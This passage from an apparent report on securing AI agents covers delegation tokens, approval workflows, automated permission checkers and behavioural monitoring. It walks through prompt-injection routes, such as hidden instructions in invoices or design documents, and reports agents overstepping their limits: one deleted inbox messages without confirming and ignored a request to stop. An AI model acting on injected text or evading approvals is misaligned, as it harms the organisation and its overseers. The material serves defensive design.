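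With the note alone, Qwen3.5-397B chose a powerful tool too early in 19.1% of scenarios instead of 38.4%. Mostly, though, it just tried all the modest tools once before turning to a powerful one. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege and retry failed tools worked better for most models:

| Model | Used a powerful tool at some point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% → 39.3% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
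| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% → 2.4% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% → 2.0% | 69.1% → 51.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B became more careful but finished fewer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but without guidance it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, even though a second try would have been enough. It did better with the instruction alone, finishing 30.0% without a powerful tool, than with both the instruction and the costs. A low rate of excessive access can therefore partly mean that an agent gives up easily, so a company should also measure completed tasks.

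An instruction to prefer modest tools is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, but it does not replace an enforced limit. The enforced budget is the more distinctive part of the proposal, and nobody has tested it yet.

### Extending the existing models or replacing them

NIST treats existing identity standards as the foundation for agents and blames many current problems on companies that do not apply them properly. Wei and Xiong think agents break an assumption behind those standards. They argue that access-control models have assumed for sixty years that trusted code determines which requests a system will receive. The nightly backup program fits this assumption, but an agent makes up its requests as it runs, partly from material written by outsiders.

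One proposal is to authorise effects instead of permissions. For example, a permission might let an invoice agent call the payment tool, whereas an authorisation of effects would let it make one payment of up to $640 to a specific supplier, without disclosing anything outside the company. Every tool would need an *effect contract*, a statement of what it does, and the system would check requests against these contracts. The proposal also covers the agent's plan, any authority it passes on, where data goes, and what the agent has already spent.

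In one of their examples, an agent has to write a report from confidential records, either locally or by sending them to an outside service. If it chooses the outside service, a system like MiniScope would correctly find the smallest set of permissions for that plan and every permission check would succeed, but the company would still have disclosed records unnecessarily. In another example, two agents are each allowed to make one purchase for the same task. Every check succeeds again, but the company ends up with two purchases.

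NIST's view better explains ordinary failures such as permanent keys and shared accounts. Some of Wei and Xiong's own evidence supports it. In a measurement they cite of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents, about 41% required no authentication, which those servers could add using an existing standard.

Wei and Xiong's view better explains harm that results from several permitted steps, particularly across systems. When Anthropic's incident-response agent asked another agent for a code fix, Slack could check only whether the first agent was allowed to post. A model based on effects would have caught the request only if the contract for posting to Slack had included the possibility that other agents might act on the message. Wei and Xiong prove several guarantees for their model, but the one for checking effects assumes that the contracts are true. An accurate contract is much harder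 to write for a message than for a payment, whose effects are fairly easy to state.

The two positions overlap more than the argument suggests. Wei and Xiong say their model continues earlier work on usage control, in which a system keeps checking a permission while it is in use. An ordinary rule can already limit effects, as when a payments system accepts only payments that match an order.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) takes a middle position, keeping the existing models but adding a way to reduce an agent's authority when the evidence for trusting it no longer holds. For example, if a trading agent queues an order shortly before a market disruption, the system lowers the agent's limits and rejects the order, even though it was within the limits when the agent placed it. Shajari has tested this only with a simulated broker.

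An experiment could help settle the dispute. Researchers would give the same agent the same tasks and attacks under two sets of controls. One would use existing standards as well as possible, with a narrow role, attribute rules and detailed tokens for each task. The other would use effect contracts. Zhou and Zhang recommend measuring the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as what the agent does, since an agent may not have found a gap in the controls. The researchers would also need to count the legitimate requests each system refused and the hours people spent writing rules and contracts.

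There would be little reason to replace the existing standards if they left few harmful effects possible. Wei and Xiong would have a strong case if much of the remaining harm came from combinations of permitted steps and effect contracts prevented it at a reasonable cost, but they have not yet measured their model in use.

Past incidents could provide some evidence sooner. Investigators could ask whether an existing control, correctly applied, would have prevented each one. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably support Wei and Xiong's view, since anyone was allowed to submit the form. A theft using a permanent key from a shared folder would support NIST's view.

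## Passing authority from people to agents and between agents

Roles and task grants limit an agent's own permissions, but agents often act with someone else's. The clerk may ask the invoice agent to clear her backlog, and the invoice agent may ask a helper agent to read the scanned pages. A clerk who takes over a task from her manager signs in as herself and uses her own role, but an agent that takes over a task often needs the authority of the person it came from. Each time authority moves, the company can lose track of who is acting or pass on too much of it.

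### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the standard that governs most transfers of authority, distinguishes two ways for one party to act for another. With *impersonation*, a clerk's invoice agent gets a token that identifies only the clerk, so the payments system treats the agent as the clerk and logs only her name. With *delegation*, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token and the log can name both the agent and the clerk.

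A company can restrict an impersonation token to one system, a few minutes or a single use, so it can be as narrow as a delegation token. But the payments system cannot distinguish the agent from the clerk, and therefore cannot apply a daily limit to the agent alone.

### One payment through token exchange

Suppose the clerk asks the invoice agent at 10:00 to pay the invoice for order 7731. The exchange could work like this:

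1. The clerk signs in, and the agent's software receives a token that identifies her. This is the *subject token*. It can include an entry that lists the invoice agent as allowed to act for her.
2. The software already holds a token for the agent's own identity, the *actor token*.
3. It sends both tokens to the authorisation server and asks for permission to prepare a payment.
4. The server checks both tokens and the company's rules about who may act for whom.
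5. The server issues a new token for the payments system, and the software sends it with the payment.

In simplified form, the new token contains:

```
{
  "aud":   "payments-system",
  "exp":   "10:15",
  "scope": "prepare-payment",
  "sub":   "accounts-clerk",
  "act":   { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

Here `aud` is the audience, `exp` the expiry time, `sub` the subject whose authority the agent is using, and `act` the actor (the agent). The clerk's original token may also have covered refunds and supplier records, but this one covers only preparing payments. The server signs the token, so the agent cannot change its contents.

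The standard lets the company decide whether to require an actor token. Without one, the server can issue only an impersonation token. The company also decides whether the software must prove its own identity before an exchange. If the company doesn't require this, anyone who steals the clerk's token can exchange it for other tokens.

A broad request can also give the agent more access than it needs. If the software requests read and write permission and names both the order database and the payments system, the token covers reading and writing in both. Requesting a separate token for each system is safer.

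If the invoice agent passes work to the helper agent, the authorisation server can issue a token that names the helper as the current actor, with the invoice agent nested inside it as an earlier one. An investigator can read the whole chain from the nested entries. But under the standard, the receiving system, here the payments system, must not use earlier actors in its decision to accept or refuse a request. So if the company distrusts an earlier agent, the authorisation server has to refuse the token exchange.

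### The intersection rule

Jones and colleagues suggest narrow scopes and short lifetimes to prevent abuse, but do not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. A company should add that rule itself. Authority should only shrink as it passes along a chain, so an agent acting for a person may do only what the person, the agent's role and the task all allow:

*E* = *P* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

Here *P* is the set of the person's permissions, *A* the set in the agent's role and *T* the set in the task grant. If the agent passes work to a helper whose role contains the permissions *H*, the helper may use only those in *E* ∩ *H*. The company can narrow this further with a grant for the helper's part of the task.

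| Permission | Clerk | Invoice agent's role | Task grant | Helper agent's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read order 7731 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prepare a payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Issue a refund | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read the mail server's log | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Email people outside the company | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The invoice agent gets the first three permissions, and the helper gets only the first. The helper can normally email outsiders because the sales department uses it to send translated documents. It loses that ability while it works on the invoice, so a hidden instruction in the scan cannot make it email the contents to an attacker.

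The rule can also block useful work. The agent might need the mail server's log to check whether an attachment arrived complete, but it cannot read the log on the clerk's behalf because she has no right to read it. The company could instead let the agent read the log under the agent's own authority, as a separate request.

Applying the rule requires a way to tell which of two permissions is narrower. Reading one invoice is narrower than reading all of them, but between editing one budget and reading every budget, neither is obviously narrower. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that any such ordering depends on the field.

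Limits can also disappear when one system translates them for another. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail, so the mail service would deliver any message to anyone even though it checks the credential properly.

### Ibrahim and Li's framework

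A token's contents stay the same until it expires, even if circumstances change. Ibrahim and Li therefore keep the record of delegations outside the token, in a graph that the company updates as people and agents pass on work. An authorisation engine consults the graph at every request. An agent may use a resource only if it meets three conditions:

- A chain of delegations leads to it from a person who may use the resource.
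- It has an active session in the right part of the organisation, such as the web department.
- The delegation covers the resource.

The company keeps its existing rules for people, and the framework adds rules for agents. A delegation can be full, or the company can limit it to certain resources, certain conditions (such as being on the office network), a set period or a set number of further handovers. The company can also require several people to approve the delegation.

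In their example, a developer, Alice, delegates to a planning agent, which lets a second agent read design documents. One document contains an instruction to push the repository's contents to the live system. The second agent may try to follow it, but the engine refuses the attempt because that agent has no permission to use the repository. A third agent could push code only if the planning agent had separately given it that authority.

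Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever their system allows an agent's request, some person has the permission, an unbroken chain of valid delegations connects that person to the agent, and the agent has a session in the right place. They leave it to the company to ensure that each agent passes on less than it received, so the framework does not by itself guarantee the intersection rule.

The checks are fast enough for ordinary use. On artificial data with up to 786,300 recorded relations, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long with the framework as without it, because a few checks were much slower.

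### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a trusted program that uses its authority for someone who lacks it. A shared agent becomes one if it gives the warehouse supervisor bank details that only the clerk may see. The database releases them because it receives a valid request from the agent's own account. A clerk might make the same mistake on the telephone, but she knows who normally asks her for such details.

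Delegation can prevent this, but only if the database checks the permissions of the token's subject as well as the agent's. If the agent's token has the supervisor as its subject, the database can then refuse a request for bank details because the supervisor isn't allowed to access them.

Ibrahim and Li's framework does not fully solve the problem for a shared agent. Its check takes the agent, the permission and the resource as inputs, but not the person who made the request. If the clerk and the supervisor have both delegated to the invoice agent in the same department, the clerk's delegation is enough to pass the check when the supervisor makes a request. A company could avoid this by running a separate agent for each person or by adding the requester to the check.

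Prompt injection is harder to deal with, because the agent really is working for the clerk when it reads the attacker's invoice. The token correctly identifies both the clerk and the agent, and the intersection of their permissions contains everything the task needs. The rule limits what the attacker can get the agent to do, but the attacker can still misuse the permissions in that intersection.

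Zhou and Zhang distinguish between informing a decision and authorising it. If a user asks an agent to send a report to Alice, a partner, a trusted directory may supply her address, since the user has already approved sending it to her. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, doing so would be a new disclosure, which needs approval from someone entitled to give it.

Restricting the form of an answer does not help much. Even a yes-or-no answer could reveal confidential data, such as whether a draft is approved.

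In a chain of agents, the agent that reads a malicious document may not be the one that does the damage. In Alice's example, the reading agent reports to the planning agent, which can pass on authority over the repository. If the planning agent concludes from the report that the task requires a code change, it may give the third agent the permission that the reading agent lacked. The engine would then find a valid chain back to Alice. To prevent this, the company could require Alice's approval before the planning agent passes on permission to change code.

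### What several agents can do together

Agents with modest permissions can also be dangerous in combination. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that a company should review what agents can enable or influence as well as what each can access. An agent that can't access a file may still be able to approve another agent's access to it, which he calls *gatekeeping*. He uses *composition* to describe how an agent's practical reach includes what other agents will do because of what it writes or sends.

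His worked example contains ten agents in an invented company. Two pairs show the problem clearly:

| | First agent | Second agent | What they can do together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation composition | Handles wire transfers and writes approvals to a signing queue | Reads the queue and a software release file | The first agent cannot read the file, but it can open the file to the second and influence it through the queue |
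| Decision manipulation | Writes the evidence for a review and wants access to a release | Reads the evidence and decides on access | The first agent can shape the decision about its own access |

To show that limits on individual agents miss these cases, Parisel measures how far apart two resources are in the company:

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the depth of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. *F* runs from 1 to 2 and rises with sensitivity. For a report in finance and a policy in engineering, both under operations at depth 1, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. (Parisel calls this a blast radius, but it measures separation and not harm.)

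In the example, no agent may reach two resources more than 0.5 apart, even through other agents. All four agents in the table meet this limit, with a largest distance of about 0.22. The problem appears only when the company also records who can approve whose access and who can influence whom.

Companies already have a similar rule for people, called separation of duties, in which one person prepares a payment and another approves it, so fraud requires two dishonest people. Suppose the wholesale company gives the second job to an approval agent that reads the invoice agent's notes. A single forged invoice could mislead the invoice agent, whose notes could then mislead the approval agent, without either agent being dishonest. The approval agent would be a better check if it read the order and the supplier's record directly.

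Parisel recommends listing which agents may influence which others, including through indirect routes such as a shared queue that one agent writes to and another reads. He treats any direct channel between agents as running both ways, because the reply to a request can also contain instructions. With such a list, Anthropic's team might have noticed that its incident-response agent could reach the coding agent through Slack.

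The method would probably produce many false alarms because it counts everything a reachable agent can do as part of the first agent's reach. It also ignores timing and treats reading a file and deleting it as equally close. Nobody has tested it on a real company's agents, so it is more useful for finding combinations to review than for deciding which to forbid.

Shared totals need a different control because the intersection rule limits the kinds of action agents can take, not the sum of their actions. For example, it would not stop two agents from each making the one purchase that a task allows. Zhou and Zhang propose that an agent reserve part of the shared total before acting. The system has to check the remaining amount and make the reservation in one indivisible step, so that two agents cannot both claim the last $640.

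If a payment times out, the agent may not know whether it went through. Ordinary software repeats the request with the same identifier, so the payments system can recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead change its plan and split the payment in two or use another tool, so the identifier no longer matches. The company should keep the original amount reserved until it knows whether the first payment went through.

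### Work that continues after the person's authority ends

An agent can keep using a person's authority after she loses it. Token exchange is a single event and does not tie the new token to the old one. In Jones and colleagues' delegation example, the agent's token expires 59 minutes after the person's. A server can also issue a refresh token, which lets the software obtain new access tokens after she goes offline.

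The company often wants the agent to keep working after the clerk ends her session, for example to finish a batch of invoices once she has gone home. But if the company dismisses her at noon, an agent with a token that lasts until one o'clock can keep preparing payments in her name. The agent's helpers may hold tokens that last even longer.

An authorisation server can set the new token to expire no later than the old one, and the company can give overnight work its own authority instead of using the clerk's. Ibrahim and Li's live graph offers more protection, because the next check fails once her permission or delegation ends. None of these measures can undo a payment already sent, and withdrawing authority from work in progress requires further controls.

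### Finished standards and drafts

Token exchange has been a finished standard since January 2020. Much of what would make it work well for agents is still in draft as of early December 2026:

- **Transaction tokens.** Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describe a token that lasts minutes or less and covers one transaction inside one organisation's systems. The working group has agreed on version 11, from July, and plans to submit it for approval in December.
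- **The identity assertion grant.** Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, let an application get access to an outside service through the identity provider that the service already trusts for sign-in. The version from May is a working-group draft.
- **The IETF draft on agents.** Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, reached version 03 in July. A working group on software identity has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. According to the abstract that the IETF (2026) published in July, it adds no new protocols but explains how to apply existing ones to agents and where they fall short.
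- **MCP authorisation.** The Model Context Protocol's authorisation specification is already published and builds on OAuth 2.1. It standardises how the two sides authenticate, but Zhou and Zhang describe its scopes as coarse. Ibrahim and Li note that OAuth 2.1 treats delegation in the same way as the older version.

Transaction tokens would probably help the wholesale company most. In the draft's example, the token contains the details of a stock order, including the share and the quantity, and every service that handles the order receives the same signed details. A token for the invoice agent could contain order 7731, the $640 amount and the account on file. The payments system could then reject a payment to a different account, provided the token's details came from the company's own database, as with a task grant.

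The draft also requires the service that issues transaction tokens to grant no more authority than the original token allowed, and to refuse the request if it cannot determine what that was. The service may still issue a token that outlasts the original, so the draft only partly solves the problem of lapsed authority. The draft does not prevent someone from copying a token and reusing it while it is valid.

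The identity assertion grant covers services outside the company, such as a courier's booking system. The clerk's identity provider can confirm her identity to those services, and the company can decide centrally which applications may connect. NIST lists both drafts among the emerging specifications that build on existing standards.

Two individual proposals would fill smaller gaps. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) would add the actor entry from token exchange to transaction tokens, so that the tokens can identify the agent as well as the person. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an actor across token types or to record whether it is a person or an agent. One product may therefore write the agent's name in a field that another does not read. Before relying on delegation, a company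 should make a test payment and check that both the person's and the agent's names appear in the payments system's own log.

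## Asking a person to approve sensitive actions

An agent with a valid token and narrow permissions can still prepare a payment that the company should not make. Companies guard against this with employees through separation of duties, where one person prepares a payment and another, who can catch the first person's mistakes, approves it. GAO, the US government's audit office, asks federal managers to prioritize controls that prevent problems in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). The control activities it covers include separation of duties, which it calls segregation of duties.

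### What an approval has to include

The person who approves the invoice agent's payments should not be the person it is working for. If a clerk asks the agent to clear her backlog and then approves its payments, she has in effect both prepared and approved them, even though the log shows two names. The engineer who maintains the agent is also a poor choice, because he can change what it prepares. The head of accounts would be a better approver.

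The approver also needs to know what will happen. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. An approver who sees "Pay $3,200 for order 8102 to an account added yesterday" has a reason to telephone the supplier, which she wouldn't have if she saw only "Allow the agent to use the payments system?" The payments system should generate this text from its own records, because an agent that has followed a hidden instruction may describe a fraudulent payment as routine.

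Many current approval prompts show a command but not its effect on files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports, and in 31 of them the user had approved such a prompt. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks ordinary, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

The system must also make the same payment that the person approved. Between approval and payment, the agent may revise its plan, or someone may change the supplier's bank details. The payments system can store the amount, account and order number with the approval and refuse any payment that differs. Zhou and Zhang describe a research design, SUDP, in which a separate custodian holds the credential and uses it only for the exact operation that the user approved.

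If the head of accounts rejects a $3,000 payment, the agent may try three payments of $1,000, so the system should block payment of the invoice as well as the original request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend letting users choose whether to reject one action or a whole approach.

An agent may act without approval even when it has been told to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to. The payments system should therefore hold each sensitive payment until a person approves it.

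### A second agent as the approver

A company might want another agent to approve sensitive actions, since it would never get tired. Several coding agents already use a separate *permission checker*, usually a language model, to decide whether each action is within what the user authorised.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested three such products on tasks like cancelling jobs and deleting old files:

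| Product | Agent's model | Checker's model | Out-of-scope actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 84 (93%) |
| Qwen Code | Qwen 3.7 Max | Qwen 3.7 Max | 28 of 35 (80%) |

Qwen Code used the same model as agent and approver and did badly, but Codex used two different models and did worse, so using a different model is not enough to make a good approver. The products differ in too many other ways to show how much sharing a model matters. Sharing one is still a reason for caution, because the same hidden instruction may mislead both copies.

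The information a checker receives may matter more than which model it uses. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent therefore cannot persuade the checker to make a bad decision, and instructions hidden in a web page do not reach the checker directly. However, if the agent cancels job 123, the checker cannot tell whether the agent found that number in a real search or made it up.

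An ordinary program can do much of the checking for the invoice agent without a model. It can compare the amount and the account number with the company's records, and a hidden instruction cannot make it ignore a mismatch. A second agent is more useful for unclear cases, such as an invoice whose description does not quite fit the order.

A second agent also cannot take responsibility for the decision. Clinton writes that only people with the authority to accept a risk should do so. OpenAI accepts reviewing models as advisers but says they should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. It is therefore better to use an approving agent to screen requests for the head of accounts than to replace her.

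### Whether people read the request

Separation of duties depends on the approver reading what she approves. Managers have always signed some papers without reading them, but an agent can ask for approval hundreds of times a day.

NIST compares this to *MFA fatigue*, an attack on people who confirm their sign-ins by phone. The attacker sends repeated prompts until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks for approval too often can train people to do the same, even without an attacker. The log then records a person's approval of an action they never really considered.

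The best measurements come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one approval prompt partway through a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic was testing a product meant to replace such prompts. Even so, real users would have to be several times more careful before a company could rely on them.

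Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, which is not a significant difference. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% against 43%). That difference remained after adjusting for how much developers used agents, which might have affected both how many incidents they heard of and how many actions they approved. Warning staff about the risk may therefore achieve little on its own.

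*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from agents in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on the code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews. Approval of human code fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the change.

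Many users switch the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. Of the 290 incident reports, 80 involved actions that the user had set the agent to approve automatically.

### When an agent asks for a password

Someone who is used to approving requests without reading them may also type a password into a request that an agent sends through the Model Context Protocol. If the password belongs to the head of accounts, the agent can then use it to approve its own payments.

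Companies already tell employees that the IT department will never ask for their password, and they can extend this rule to agents. An agent that needs more access should send the user to the identity provider's sign-in page, which issues a token without showing the agent the password. A physical security key also helps, because an employee cannot type it into a chat. The software around the agent can also block questions that ask for passwords or codes, although it will miss some wordings.

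### The time it takes to approve 400 invoices

Suppose the invoice agent asks for permission three times per invoice, to open the attachment, read the supplier's record and prepare the payment. With 400 invoices, that makes 1,200 requests a day. At ten seconds each, they take 12,000 seconds, or about 3.3 hours:

| What the head of accounts approves | Requests a day | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
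| Every step | 1,200 | 10 seconds | 3.3 hours |
| Every payment | 400 | 30 seconds | 3.3 hours |
| Payments above $1,000 | 20 | 1 minute | 20 minutes |

If the approver reviews each payment once instead of at every step, she spends the same total time but has three times as long to look at each request. If she reviews only the 20 largest payments, the work takes a small part of her morning and she has time to check the account number on each one.

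The threshold leaves 380 payments that nobody reads. A fraudster can send an invoice for $990, or divide a large one into several small ones. Limits on the daily total and on payments to each supplier reduce the loss, but they do not reveal which invoices are false. If one of the 380 is false, checking 19 at random each day would have only a 5% chance of catching it, but would probably uncover a fraud that continued for months.

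The amount is also a poor guide to some kinds of harm. Renewing a subscription may cost little but commit the company to a contract, and changing a supplier's bank account costs nothing in itself but could misdirect the next payment. Approval thresholds should therefore depend on an action's consequences, and a person should approve every new bank account, whatever the amount. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a similar approach in Codex, which lets an agent work freely inside a sandbox and requests approval only when an action would cross the boundary.

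Someone has to sort actions by consequence before the sensitive ones can be sent to a person for approval, and automatic sorting makes mistakes. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools into categories, such as deleting or spending, based on their descriptions. When he simulated a rule that banned a category, 14% of the tools that belonged in it got through. A company with only a few tools can avoid these mistakes by sorting them by hand.

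### Approving a whole plan

A person can also approve a plan once instead of approving each step. NIST mentions "flight plans" for agents as a way to reduce fatigue. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and then of the finished code. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands, although some may have just wanted a different approach.

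When a person approves an agent's plan in advance, the plan is often incomplete. For example, if the head of accounts approves a plan to pay every invoice that matches an order, the plan would not mention a forged invoice that arrives two hours later. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first and asking again if the agent needs more access.

The invoice agent could similarly match the day's invoices first, then show her one list of proposed payments with new accounts and unusual amounts at the top. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming in the middle of a task to confirming at the end. Confirming payments mid-task is also safer because the money has not left the account yet.

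### Rules that users write themselves

Reusable rules let people decide in advance what an agent may always do, what it must ask about and what it may never do. Yan compared such rules with two alternatives in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. The participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the agent's task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

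| How participants controlled the agent | Requests each person saw | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model decided which actions to ask about | 10 | 54% |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 on average | 40% |

The people who wrote rules did worst, although the difference between them and the middle group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They received fewer requests than the people who were asked about every action, but approved more of the excess actions (67% compared with 40%). Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study cannot show this.

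A company can avoid some of this by having the finance department write firm rules instead of leaving them to each user. "Never pay an account less than a day old" is easy to enforce, but it will occasionally delay payment to a genuine supplier. Rules that people create by clicking "don't ask again" deserve less trust. One tired click could grant permanent permission, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

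### Automated reviewers

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or control. Developers are moving towards automated review. It is now the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). When the reviewer blocks a risky action, Claude tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

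In the experiment where people blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89%, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. But Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in the tests by Yang and colleagues, probably because the tasks were different. Anthropic tested clearly dangerous commands, while most of the out-of-scope actions broke limits that nobody had told the checker about. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only her own.

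When Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to the requests, the checkers approved 8–26% of the same kind of actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Giving the checkers stronger models had not reliably helped. The agents improved too, trying no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the limits stated. The researchers took the limits from the benchmark's answers, so the limits were complete, but a company's own written limits may not be.

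Automated reviewers also interpret consent too broadly. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone too far, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17%. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Codex sometimes made a different mistake. It rated actions as poorly authorised but approved them anyway because the possible damage seemed small.

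Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The wholesale company could let an automated reviewer check the 380 smaller payments against written limits, such as "only for goods on an existing order, and only to the account on file". The payments system would enforce the same limits, and the head of accounts would approve or reject the 20 large payments and any new bank account.

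## Setting a baseline of normal agent behaviour

Approval rules cover only the actions that a company has thought to mark as sensitive. To notice other unusual behaviour, such as an invoice agent reading far more orders than it has invoices, the company needs a *baseline*, a description of what a principal normally does. It can learn a baseline from past records or write one based on the principal's purpose. Products that monitor employees mostly learn it from past records.

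### Profiling an employee

Security teams call this kind of monitoring *user and entity behaviour analytics* (UEBA). The entities are devices, programs and anything else that isn't a person. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes a typical product, which compares each of an employee's actions with her usual places and devices, her own history, her peers and the whole organisation. The product identifies her peers partly from the security groups and mailing lists she belongs to. It gives small groups more weight, because two people on a six-person mailing list are more likely to do similar work than two people on an all-staff list.

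These comparisons work best together. If the clerk fails to sign in from Portugal, she may just be on holiday and have mistyped her password. The attempt is more suspicious if she has never signed in from there and her peers rarely do.

*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at the bank Wells Fargo that profiles each user's activity over the previous 14 days. It counts the applications she opened, the internet addresses and devices that used her credentials, and the kinds of request she made. It also calculates the share of her sign-ins that succeeded. The method accounts for known business events, such as a quarter-end batch job, to reduce false alarms.

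### Why hours, places and devices stop helping

These profiles depend on physical facts about people. The clerk sleeps, can be in only one place and can read only so many orders in an hour. An agent has none of these limits:

| Feature | The clerk | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | A sign-in at 3 a.m. is unusual | It works at night by design |
| Place | Two distant cities within an hour suggest a stolen password | Copies may run in two data centres at once |
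| Device | She rarely gets a new laptop | Each task may start on a new temporary machine |
| Speed | She cannot open 500 files in a minute | It can |
| Failed sign-ins | Usually a typing mistake | Software doesn't mistype, so a failure means more |
| Peers | Other clerks | Other copies of the agent, which share its faults |

In *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, a proposal for monitoring agents, Sharif (2026) estimates that agents produce events at 10 to 1,000 times the rate of human users. An alarm set for human event rates would go off constantly.

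Microsoft has adapted some of its sign-in checks for agents. As of May 2026, Entra learned each agent's normal activity and flagged unfamiliar resources and sudden increases in sign-ins. It also flagged failed attempts to reach resources the agent had no permission for. These checks work well for detecting stolen credentials, because a thief will probably use them somewhere new. They are less useful against a hidden instruction in an invoice, since the agent may sign in to the same systems as usual and change only the bank account.

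### What to measure instead

A useful profile of an agent describes its work. For the invoice agent it might contain the following (the figures are invented):

| Feature | Normal | Worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Tools called | The same five | A call to a data-export tool |
| Order of calls | Finds the order, then prepares the payment | Prepares a payment without finding an order |
| Arguments | Pays the account on file | Tries another account |
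| Data volume | One or two orders per invoice | 300 orders for one invoice |
| Destinations | Mailbox, database, payments system, model provider | Any other address |
| Refusals | Almost none | Refusals from several tools |
| Cost | 2 cents of model use per invoice | $1 per invoice |
| Who gave the task | The nightly schedule or accounts staff | The warehouse supervisor |

A high cost may only mean that the agent is stuck in a loop, but it can also mean that somebody has given it extra work.

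Blocked calls don't need a learned baseline, because the company has already decided that they must not run. SecureAuth, an identity software vendor, raises an alert when calls from a user's agents to five or more different tools are blocked within an hour. An agent that keeps retrying one broken tool doesn't trigger the alert, which is sensible, because trying many forbidden tools looks much more like a search for a way around the rules.

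Sharif's proposal includes the Herfindahl index, which measures how concentrated an agent's payments are by summing the squares of the recipients' shares. If ten suppliers receive equal amounts, the index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If one receives 70% and the other nine share the rest equally, it rises to 0.5. A fraud that diverts many payments to one account would increase the index, but so would a large order from an honest supplier.

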